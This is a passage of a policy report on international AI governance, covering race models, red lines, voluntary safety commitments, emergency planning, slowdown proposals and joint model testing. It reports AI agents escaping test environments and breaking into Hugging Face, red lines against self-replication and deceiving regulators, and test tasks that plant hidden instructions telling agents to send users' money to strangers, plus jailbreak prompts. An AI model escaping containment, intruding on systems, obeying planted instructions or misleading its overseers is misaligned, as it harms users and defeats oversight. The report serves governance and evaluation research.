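Developers have a fair idea of what their own systems can do, so governments can only choose between keeping that knowledge private and making it public. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought it realistic that teams wouldn't know even their own capabilities, because researchers then knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. They suggested encouraging teams to share what they know when enmity is low and skill matters little, and to keep it to themselves otherwise, though they admitted that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

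### When luck decides part of the race

In this model the state with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. A state with a lead of *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.2, it wins 60 per cent of the time when *m* is 2 and 98 per cent when *m* is 20.

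This change makes openness look better. In the main example, with enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge until *m* reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that. Two states that learn they are level have little reason to cut corners if doing so hardly improves their odds, and a state that learns it is far behind may stop trying to catch up. Knowing nothing is still at least as safe as private knowledge.

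They expect races to become more decisive towards the end. American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission around 1940, before the bomb looked achievable. By the same logic, governments should exchange information about AI capabilities early, while nobody thinks the next advance will decide the race. Developers at the frontier have so far kept overtaking one another, which suggests that a small lead decides little. But a government that expects AI to speed up AI development may believe a small lead could become permanent, and that belief determines how it reacts to news of a close rival.

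### Catching a rival that breaks its promise

In both of these models, each team chooses its safety level once. In a longer race, information also lets each side respond when the other stops holding back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up or slow down at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading company gets ahead of the safety research, it risks a disaster that would end both companies' profits.

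They then assumed that new systems stay hidden inside a company for a while before release. If safety research moves at half the companies' top speed, a company that secretly races for six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival notices. At low risk, the companies can't sustain restraint, however short the delay. At medium risk, they can sustain it only if the delay is short enough, and at high risk, they can sustain it with any delay. But as in the assurance game, mutual racing is also a stable outcome, so openness makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

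Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the delay by letting outside evaluators work inside companies and track unreleased systems. They wrote about companies but think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), is less encouraging. It considers companies that can stop for good but learn of each other's decision only after a delay. If the delay is long, both may race until disaster strikes. A shorter delay prevents this when each company is sure that the other would stop too, but it can do harm when they doubt it. A company that expects to hear quickly loses little by racing on while it waits for proof that its rival has stopped, and if both wait, neither stops.

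In one worked example, each company thinks there is only about an 8 per cent chance that its rival would ever stop. Stopping together is still possible if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average. It is impossible if the average delay is between about 0.6 and 2.3 units. Below about 0.6 units, stopping alone becomes worthwhile. The units don't correspond to months or years, so governments can't use these numbers to set a target. But a modest increase in openness between distrustful rivals could be worse than none.

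### What people and states have done

A laboratory experiment gives some support to the idea that people react to a rival's position. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put 338 people into two-player races. In each round, players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps. Unsafe development also paid more immediately, but it raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum chance was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

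The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, but found no significant difference. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. They also tended to take more risks when behind, but this result was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the full analysis. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so other teams need to repeat the experiment. The experiment also can't show whether secrecy would have been safer, because all players could see what their opponents had done.

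Evidence from real races is harder to interpret. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare two American reactions to Soviet rockets. In October 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build its own missiles. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union only 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible information about the small Soviet arsenal might have prevented this race. They think information intensified competition in the case of Sputnik, also in October 1957. The satellite revealed that the Soviet Union was a close rival, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later.

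The two cases overlap more than this suggests. A version of the Soviet Union's new long-range missile carried Sputnik into orbit, so the same public event fed both American fears. The United States also kept adding missiles after it learned in 1961 that it was ahead, and had more than 1,000 by 1965. Both cases are also better evidence about the speed of each programme than about its safety.

### Five kinds of information

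The race models deal mainly with information about capability levels. Governments could share other kinds of information, and the balance of benefit and harm varies considerably from one kind to another.

| What governments share | Likely benefit | Likely harm | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety methods | Precautions cost everyone less | Some methods also make a system more useful | Race model; a nuclear precedent |
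| Incident warnings | Others can close the same gap | Too much detail helps attackers | Evidence from hotlines, aviation and cyberattacks |
| Test results | Governments agree on how large a danger is | Attackers learn which system to use | Models that disagree; judgement |
| Capability levels | Cheating becomes visible | Close rivals may cut corners | Models that disagree; ambiguous history |
| Model details | Outsiders can check a developer's claims | Theft, misuse, and help for a rival | Evidence of theft; race models |

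Safety methods are the easiest to share. If the teams in the two-team race share a new method that halves how much precautions slow them down, the leader's safety level becomes *D*/(0.5*e*). With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster then falls from 60 to 20 per cent, the same as if enmity had halved. The leader would be safer still if it kept the method to itself, because the method would then add to its lead. But this assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. Real developers that come second release their systems too, which is the main reason to share. American officials made a similar judgement in 1962, when they publicly described the coded locks that keep unauthorised people from setting off a nuclear weapon, partly so that the Soviet Union would adopt something like them.

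It matters who hears a warning first. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes a game in which an AI system advises both an attacker and a defender. Telling both everything leaves the defender's expected payoff at 1/2, but telling both only part raises it to 3/4. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) favours giving defenders a temporary head start with AI models that can find security flaws, rather than releasing the models publicly. Some of its inputs are language models' estimates of AI abilities, so its exact figures deserve little weight.

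The 2017 WannaCry attack shows both the value and the limits of a head start. In April that year, a group published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency. A month later, attackers used one of them in WannaCry, which disrupted about a third of hospital trusts in England. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many organisations hadn't installed it. If a government collected detailed reports of AI weaknesses, those reports would be equally worth stealing.

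Test results can persuade governments that a danger is real. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a higher risk makes restraint easier to sustain, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to halt work on AI that surpasses humans. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes instead that the players race however large the catastrophe. Reassuring results could weaken restraint, but that is no reason to hide them, since a government that publishes only alarming results will soon lose its readers' trust. It makes sense to withhold only the method. Other governments need to know that a model helped novices plan a biological attack, and under what conditions, but they don't need the prompts that made it do so.

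Sharing is least certain to lower the risk when the information is about capability levels. The models support disclosure when the rivals are far apart in capability, when luck still matters, or when disclosure helps them monitor a promise to hold back. The models weigh against it when two distrustful rivals are close in capability and both think the next step will be decisive. Many people would describe the United States and China that way, so the two governments should probably tie such disclosures to an agreement on restraint.

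Model details are the most dangerous to hand over. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run it and try to remove its safeguards. Even partial knowledge can help a rival a great deal. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that spying probably sped up the Soviet atomic bomb by a year or two. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that when rivalry is moderate, a country that is behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up, so a leak that helps it catch up could create a new danger. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) criticises the view that a government should race and also try to slow its rivals down. A government that took this view could use details of a rival's chips or suppliers to decide what to restrict.

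However, a leading country can sometimes trade technical knowledge for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the lagging country gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being ahead are large, the pact works only if the gap between the two countries is of certain sizes.

### Politics and honest mistakes

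These models assume that each state is a single player that understands what it is told, but in a real government, information passes through organisations with their own interests. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave some of the highest estimates of the Soviet arsenal, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. A report that China had nearly caught up would strengthen their case, even if it came with a proposal for joint safety work. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* adds that military planners, intelligence analysts, scientists and politicians judge uncertainty differently even within one government, so they may draw different conclusions from the same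 test result.

Armstrong and colleagues also assume that teams know how safe their own work is, although they suggest adding uncertainty about safety as a refinement. If the leading team believes its safety level is 0.8 but it is really 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent rather than the 20 per cent it expects. Competition makes such mistakes more serious, because when two equally careful teams misjudge the precautions they need, the one that underestimates them works faster and is more likely to win.

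Developers overestimated their precautions in the summer of 2026, when their agents escaped from test environments. A warning about such a mistake doesn't reveal who is ahead in AI development.

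## Agreeing in advance on what to prevent: red lines, emergency plans and a slower pace

A warning about an escaped AI agent reaches other governments only after something has gone wrong. To prevent a disaster, governments would have to agree beforehand on what to stop and what each will do. Such an agreement, a prevention and control mechanism, needs a named danger, a measurable threshold, a required response and someone responsible for carrying it out.

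A town on a river may have all four. The danger is a flood in the low streets, and the threshold is four metres on the gauge at the bridge. When the water reaches that mark, the duty engineer has to close the flood gates and order people to leave. Officials would argue about the river's height as it rose if there were no gauge, and if no engineer were responsible, everyone might see the reading and wait for somebody else to act.

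For frontier AI, scientists and governments have named plenty of dangers but have made much less progress on the other parts.

### The Beijing red lines

At the March 2024 IDAIS meeting in Beijing, Chinese and Western scientists proposed five red lines, or things that AI must never do or be used for (IDAIS, *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

| Red line | What the scientists would rule out | What a rule would still have to define |
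|---|---|---|
| Replication or improvement | A system that can copy or improve itself, or build an equally able one, without explicit human approval and help | How specific the approval must be |
| Power seeking | Actions that "unduly" increase a system's power and influence | How much is undue |
| Help with weapons | Substantially increasing people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction | How much is substantial, and compared with what |
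| Cyberattacks | A system that can carry out attacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | How large a loss is serious |
| Deception | A system that can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about the other four lines | How often is consistently |

The red lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception cover what a system can do, so a developer would cross one by building a model with the ability, even if the model never used it. Testers can look for an ability before release, which is a big advantage, but such a rule can also prohibit systems that defenders need, such as Anthropic's Mythos.

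OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but whether they crossed the red line on cyberattacks depends on how much harm counts as serious, and nobody had the authority to decide.

The scientists also outlined how to enforce the red lines. Each country would make developers register models and training runs above a certain size or capability. National regulators would adopt matching requirements, and an international audit would check them. Companies from a country that failed the audit could lose access to global markets. That threat would work best against a small exporter and less well against the United States or China, which have huge markets at home and supply the models other countries want.

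They put the burden of proof on developers, and this matters as much as the lines themselves. Developers would have to show convincingly that a model would not cross a line.

### The Global Call and its deadline

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an open letter from September 2025, urged governments to reach an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines", with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the campaign. More than 300 prominent people have signed the letter, including Bengio, Ressa, Xue Lan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

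The letter proposes no particular red line. The organisers give only examples, and want scientists and diplomats to negotiate the wording. Some examples concern how people use AI, such as letting it decide to launch nuclear weapons or using it for mass surveillance. Others concern what AI systems do, such as replicating themselves without authorisation. One would forbid developers to build a system that people can't switch off immediately if they lose control of it. Leaving the wording open probably made the letter easier to sign. The 300 signatories support the idea of red lines, but their signatures are little evidence of how many would accept any particular one.

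By early December 2026 governments had not agreed on red lines, and they had missed the main opportunities the organisers had suggested. The organisers hoped countries would endorse a first set at the New Delhi summit in February, but the summit set no thresholds. They hoped the UN Dialogue would define a set in Geneva in July, but the co-chairs did not mention frontier risks in their four points of convergence. They also wanted a thematic brief from the UN Panel, but red lines are not among its announced topics.

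Their last suggestion was for the UN General Assembly, or a group of willing states, to open negotiations by the end of the year. The leaders who joined Finland and Norway's call in September came closest to this, but proposed no thresholds. On 24 November Guterres told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The day before, he had given governments another year to develop a framework, so he does not expect one before late 2027.

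As further progress, the organisers cite six workshops they have held in five countries, and report that the same six dangers came up in all of them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and harm to children. The agreement may be looser than that, since The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) also has sections on human rights and on AI systems that control critical infrastructure by themselves. The organisers also count JD Vance among the political leaders who support binding international guardrails, which is hard to reconcile with his warning in Paris against too much regulation.

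Better evidence comes from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty banning these weapons. According to the organisers, in a March 2026 report it began to list the ways people could misuse AI to make them. It already has a treaty, inspectors and the trust of most governments, so one red line could become a working rule there sooner than in a new institution.

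### The limit that Washington and Beijing share

The American and Chinese leaders have put one limit on AI in writing. At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary made the same point. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser said the two countries had never made this statement before.

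The statement names a danger, and responsibility is fairly clear because the top leaders of both countries decide whether to use nuclear weapons. But the statement sets no threshold for how much control a human must have. "Human control" could describe a president with an hour and several sources of information, or one with two minutes to accept or reject a computer's recommendation. An AI system that wrongly reported incoming missiles could lead a person to make a terrible decision without either government breaking its word. The statement also includes no way to detect a breach or respond to one.

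Both governments also gave up little by making this promise. American policy had required a human "in the loop" since at least 2022, and neither government was known to want a computer to launch its missiles. But a promise not to do something neither side wants still has value if each fears the other might do it, as in the assurance game.

The understanding Bessent described after the November 2026 Shenzhen meeting is wider. Rediff reported that it would cover all "major military actions", but no written statement from the talks includes it.

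### Turning one red line into a rule

Suppose governments wanted to make the Beijing line on weapons usable for one case, a model that helps people with no specialist training to make a biological weapon. They would have to decide what "substantially" means. They might test novices on a set of harmless laboratory tasks that need similar skills, and say that a model crosses the line if novices who use it are at least twice as likely to complete the set as novices who have only the internet.

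To test a model, an institute recruits 200 novices and divides them at random into two groups of 100. Five succeed in the group with only internet access, and 15 succeed in the group that also has the model. The model appears to have tripled the success rate, which is well over the threshold. But with only 20 successes in total, luck could explain much of the difference. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.1 to 7.9, so the model might barely help or might raise the success rate nearly eightfold.

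The outcome then depends on who has the burden of proof, because the test with 200 people leaves ratios both above and below two possible. The developer fails if it has to show that its model stays below the threshold, as the Beijing scientists wanted, and the regulator fails if it has to show that the model crosses it. A test with 2,000 people and the same success rates would narrow the range to between 2.2 and 4.1, enough to show that the model crosses the threshold, but few institutes could afford that for every new model.

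More testing can't answer some of the other questions. No experiment can show that doubling is too much but a 90 per cent increase is acceptable. The starting point also matters, since a rise from one novice in 10,000 to two is less alarming than a rise from one in 20 to two. And someone has to judge how well the harmless tasks stand in for the real ones.

If testers compare each new model with the models already on sale, they can miss a large increase that builds up in small steps. Ten successive models that each raise the success rate by 15 per cent would together quadruple it, though none would come close to doubling it alone. Governments could avoid this by using the tools available on a fixed date as the baseline for every new model.

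They also have to decide whether to test the model with its safeguards on or off. For a model that runs only on the developer's computers, it makes sense to leave the safeguards on, as they will be for customers, and have testers try to get around them. For an open-weight model, it makes more sense to switch them off first, because users can remove many of them.

The response could have several levels. Below an early-warning level, the developer may release the model. Between that level and the red line, it must add safeguards and repeat the test. At the red line, it may not release the model, must protect the weights against theft and must tell the national regulator within a fixed time, for example two days. The regulator should decide which level applies, because the developer loses money from a delay. Someone at the regulator must be able to make that decision outside working hours and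 without waiting for the minister.

### What became of the Seoul commitments

Companies have already tried something similar. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 of them, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit, with thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* calls such thresholds one of the only mechanisms by which companies may be willing to refuse a release.

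On paper, the companies kept much of their promise. About a dozen had published frameworks by the end of 2025. That year, several added safeguards against biological misuse in response to a threshold. No government agreement on frontier AI has set a threshold that led to a response.

But each company chose its own thresholds, ran its own tests and judged the results. The organisers of the Global Call quote OpenAI's rule for a model with critical cyberattack abilities, which requires the company to halt further development until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards" good enough for that level. OpenAI writes those standards, so it also decides when the halt ends. In April 2025 it added that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is understandable for a company in a race, but it means that the least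 careful developer can lower the standard for the others.

Ministers at Seoul accepted a role in identifying thresholds. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, reminded them of this before the Paris summit in its *Policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit*, but in Paris they let the subject drop. If they had completed the work, all the companies would have faced the same thresholds, and no company could have relaxed them on its own.

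The frameworks had another gap, which became clear in the summer of 2026. They mostly dealt with what a model might do after it was released or stolen, but the agents that escaped that summer were still being tested. A company could have kept to its release thresholds and still let an agent into somebody else's computers.

Companies have since made more promises of this kind. In September 2026 six American developers and chip makers signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures with no formal enforcement, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). On 9 November seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral, signed a text at a remote meeting convened by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. They promised to disclose known risks and to build in ways to interrupt their models. Non-sensitive test results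 would go into a public directory. The French presidency gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

### Preparing for an emergency

At the IDAIS meeting in Venice in September 2024, six months after the Beijing meeting, the scientists proposed a design with three components, intended to supply what the red lines lacked.

Under emergency preparedness agreements, countries would set up an international body of their AI safety authorities. This body would ensure that each country adopts a minimum set of measures: registration of models, disclosure by developers, and tripwires, which are signals fixed in advance that require someone to act. The authorities would also draw up emergency plans and arrange how to report incidents.

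Under a safety assurance framework, each developer would have to show its own government that its models will not cross the red lines. The amount of proof required would depend on early-warning thresholds set below the red lines. A model below these thresholds would need only limited testing, but for a model above them, the developer would have to submit a safety case, a structured, quantitative argument that should convince other scientists that the system is safe. Engineers already prepare safety cases for nuclear reactors. The developer would also monitor the model after release and shut it down safely if people used it in conditions that the safety case had not covered.

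Finally, states, companies and philanthropists would pay for independent research into safety and into ways of checking claims made by developers or other countries without exposing their secrets.

The Venice scientists did not say how far below a red line the early warning should be. The right gap depends on how quickly the ability grows and how often developers test for it. Suppose the ability doubles every four months and developers test every six. A model just under the early-warning level at one test could then have a successor 2.8 times as capable at the next. Governments would have to set the early-warning level at about 35 per cent of the red line to be sure of a warning before a model reached it. If developers tested every two months, 71 per cent would be enough, and fewer models would trigger the warning.

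Chinese institutions have proposed mechanisms too, including the World Internet Conference, an international organisation in Beijing that grew out of China's annual internet conference in Wuzhen, in a December 2025 report. In 2023, China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, had already asked the Security Council for "effective risk warning and response mechanisms" and said he wanted countries to ensure that risks beyond human control do not occur. His speech appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California organisation that campaigns for an international halt to the most advanced AI and so had a reason to pick out encouraging statements. MIRI also noted that TC260, China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI, has asked whether AI might develop faster than people can anticipate or control, and lists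 disobedience and deception among the risks of models. These statements still show that Chinese officials name some of the same dangers as the Beijing scientists, though Zhang gave no threshold for any of them.

These proposals give little detail on what governments would do in the first hours of an emergency. The Finnish and Norwegian call would have an institution convene them, which helps only if they arrive with options. Suppose a company discovers that a model it is testing can copy itself onto other companies' computers and may already have done so. An emergency plan would set out who calls the meeting and how soon. It would list what participants may be asked to do the same day, such as telling data centres to look for the model's files, cutting the network connections of infected machines, or suspending access to similar models, and which officials can order these measures without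 a new law. Governments could prepare most of this without settling where the red lines are.

### Proposals to slow down

A red line stops one kind of system, while a slower pace of AI development would give governments and scientists more time for everything else. At the fastest rate the UN Panel cited, the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, so it would grow 64-fold during two years of negotiations. If it doubled every eight months instead, it would grow eightfold, and a treaty based on the systems of the first year would be more likely to fit those of the third.

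An open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* made the case for a slower pace in July 2026. On 8 September, a former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, warned that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, put the chance above 10 per cent. A few days later Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, called for slower development, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, but people rarely say such things about their own employer's product.

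Amodei's essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for developers to admit outside evaluators, then for the industry to coordinate its pace, and finally for governments to cooperate worldwide. The evaluators would have access like that of employees, to check whether a company follows its safety practices and to report misbehaviour by its AI, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

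Admitting evaluators does not by itself slow AI development. Coordination among companies would, but it is much harder to achieve. A company that holds back alone loses customers to one that doesn't, and an agreement among competitors to delay their products could break competition law unless governments permit it. The industry is also divided. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead at full speed. But VOA reported that Meta's own chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November that researchers would have to leave the "default path" if people were to keep control.

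More than 60 civil-society organisations and experts asked for a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI, according to the headline of the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat in the US House of Representatives, called for an urgent pause and a ban on superintelligence. The leaders who joined the Finnish and Norwegian call did not ask for even a slowdown.

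In Shenzhen, President Trump explained why he declines. He opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, saying such rules would destroy its tremendous potential. He called the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements that people have to watch, and was proud of the American lead. On this view, the benefits are large and will come soon, and a slowdown would risk losing the lead to China.

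The Chinese government sounds more cautious. At the White House in September, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). But such safeguards need not mean a slower pace, and Trump claimed that Xi, like him, wanted to leave AI as it was. China's official policy gives development and security equal weight, and its leaders present AI as a way for poorer countries to catch up. They also have a strategic reason to refuse a slowdown, because if both countries slowed equally, the Americans would keep their large lead in computing power. American export controls already slow China's developers.

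A conditional promise might suit both governments better. They could agree to slow down only if a model crossed a stated threshold, for example if tests showed that it could copy itself and evade attempts to delete it. The promise would require nothing of either government now, and one that thinks the danger is exaggerated would expect never to have to act on it. However, they would need to agree on a measurable threshold, which every forum has so far avoided.

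### Objections to red lines

Critics can fairly call the red lines too vague, because words such as "unduly" and "substantially" would let almost any developer claim to comply. The organisers of the Global Call answer that negotiators should settle the definitions, and the example of the 200 novices suggests that they could do so for weapons. Defining a limit on power seeking would be much harder, because a company's AI system also gains influence when it wins customers or negotiates a contract, and scientists have no agreed test for when such gains become undue. Governments would do well to start with weapons and cyberattacks and leave power seeking to researchers for now.

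Precise thresholds give a developer a reason to stop looking for problems when its model falls just short of one, for example by multiplying the novices' success rate by 1.9. The early-warning levels weaken this incentive, because the developer would still have to produce a safety case.

Another objection is that it is too early to set thresholds. The science is young, and a bad threshold may be hard to remove once it is in a treaty. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, but developers keep learning to do more with less computing power, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below that number. CFG's *AI risk thresholds* argues that reasonable thresholds, even imperfect ones, would protect the public better than going ahead without standards while waiting for certainty.

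The 1987 Montreal Protocol, the treaty that saved the ozone layer, supports the reply. When governments adopted it, scientists were still arguing about what had caused the hole over Antarctica. The negotiators agreed to halve the use of the main suspected chemicals and to review the science regularly. Within five years, as the evidence grew stronger, governments moved to a complete ban. They could begin early because they had made the treaty easy to tighten. They also had an advantage that AI negotiators lack, because manufacturers could develop and sell substitutes for the chemicals.

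The most serious objection is that powerful states will not bind themselves. The organisers point to treaties that rivals signed during the Cold War, including the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975. But that convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The organisers' better example is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which does have inspectors. Under it, governments have destroyed all 72,000 tonnes of their declared stockpiles.

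They also mention the treaties banning landmines and nuclear weapons, which smaller countries negotiated without the largest military powers. Members of the landmine treaty destroyed tens of millions of mines. No state with nuclear weapons has joined the treaty against them, and it has not removed any warheads. Frontier AI is more like the nuclear case, because so few countries have it. A treaty without the United States and China could still establish thresholds and train inspectors, but it would not stop a dangerous model in either country.

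Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore. If so, preparing thresholds and emergency plans beforehand still matters, because a crisis leaves little time to write them. Governments could adopt the convention on early notification so soon after Chernobyl partly because negotiators worked from voluntary guidelines on the same subject that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published in 1985.

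## Joint testing, verification and proposals for an international agency

A red line on biological weapons would work only if testers in different countries reached the same conclusion about the same model. If Japanese testers found that a model tripled novices' success rate and British testers found no effect, their governments would argue about the tests. Ten institutes and government offices have practised testing together since 2024 in what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

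### A network of testers

The network grew out of the agreement at the Seoul summit to link national AI safety institutes. Its members first met in San Francisco in November 2024, where they signed a mission statement and reviewed a first joint test, according to Jackson (2024), in *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*. They came from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the same ten after a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. (UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.)

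China is not a member, although Chinese experts founded the China AI Safety and Development Association partly so that it could talk to such institutes. Members can test China's open-weight models, but they have no joint arrangement for examining Chinese models before release or comparing methods with Chinese testers.

At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members dropped "safety" from the network's name and made Britain its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the new name as a "re-focus" that reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) places the change in a wider trend, since the British and American institutes had already removed the word from their names. The Trump administration probably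 finds measurement easier to support than safety, and the United States did stay in the network. "Measurement" also describes the members' work fairly well, since none of their joint work covers what a government should do with a bad result.

By July 2026 they had completed their first guidance for outside testers. It covers how to choose a benchmark, how to keep settings and scoring comparable, and how to draw out a model's full capabilities, since a test done with little effort can make a model look harmless. Canada's institute added a paper on what testers should publish. It recommends openness about aims and methods but withholding test questions on chemical, biological and cyber weapons. Countries that want to compare results on those subjects will therefore need a private way to share the questions.

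### The three joint tests

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | General knowledge, invented answers, languages | Safeguards in different languages; cybersecurity | Agents: fraud, data leaks, cybersecurity |
| Led by | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore (languages) | Singapore (fraud and leaks), Britain (cybersecurity) |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (languages) | One closed, one open-weight (fraud and leaks) |
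| Languages | Several, including Swahili and Yoruba | 10 | 9 (fraud and leaks) |

Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the network's first joint testing exercise as a "proof-of-concept". The three institutes that led it reported that seemingly small differences in method could change the results. This could be a problem for any treaty that relies on test scores.

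*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on the language tests in the second exercise. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). A third model judged the two tested models' answers, and then people who knew each language judged them too. On average, the human judges accepted 85 per cent of one model's answers and 74 per cent of the other's. Safeguards were slightly weaker in most languages than in English, and weakest against jailbreaking.

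The third exercise tested agents. For the part on fraud and data leaks, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools such as email and bank transfers. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were harmless but led the agent to a file or web page with a hidden instruction, such as one to send the user's money to a stranger. An agent passed a task if it refused the criminal request or ignored the hidden instruction. On average, the larger model passed 46 per cent of its tasks and the smaller one 23 per cent.

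These pass rates make the agents look more dangerous than they were, because an agent could also fail an innocent task by being unable to use the tools. About 30 per cent of the innocent tasks in English failed this way. A regulator would need to distinguish incompetent agents from harmful ones, because an incompetent agent's successor may be harmful once it can use the tools.

### Do two countries' tests agree?

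The three exercises do not fully show which members can evaluate AI independently, because each was mostly a single test to which many members contributed. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviews every member's documented role. In each exercise, the institutes in charge also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Canada and Kenya have no documented role in running a model in any of the three. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but the lead institute ran them and scored them with its own instruments. The United States did not take part in that exercise.

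The exercises still showed that models behave fairly consistently when everyone uses the same questions and software. Singapore repeated the second test three times in English and twice in Japanese, and the results were consistent enough that it used a single run for the analysis. In the third exercise, South Korea varied a setting that controls how random a model's answers are and found no significant effect on safety.

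Judgements of the answers are much less consistent. One prompt asked how a rogue agent might disable copyright enforcement, and a model gave similar answers in English and French. The English judge thought the answer too vague to help a criminal, but the French judge did not. Another prompt asked about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so the model had no reason under Canadian law to refuse. Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80 per cent of the mismatches between verdicts in English and other languages to differences in what the models wrote, and the rest may have come from the judges.

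Using a machine as the judge would remove the national differences but add other errors. In French, a model refused to reveal a secret password but added that it was not "Delta012", which was the actual password. The machine judge marked the secret as safe. In 800 Japanese answers, human judges found 111 unacceptable ones. The machine caught only 52, though it raised no false alarms. In tests of agents, the two machine judges disagreed with people in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the judge and the language. They disagreed most in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and India has no institute in the network to check the Telugu and Hindi judgments.

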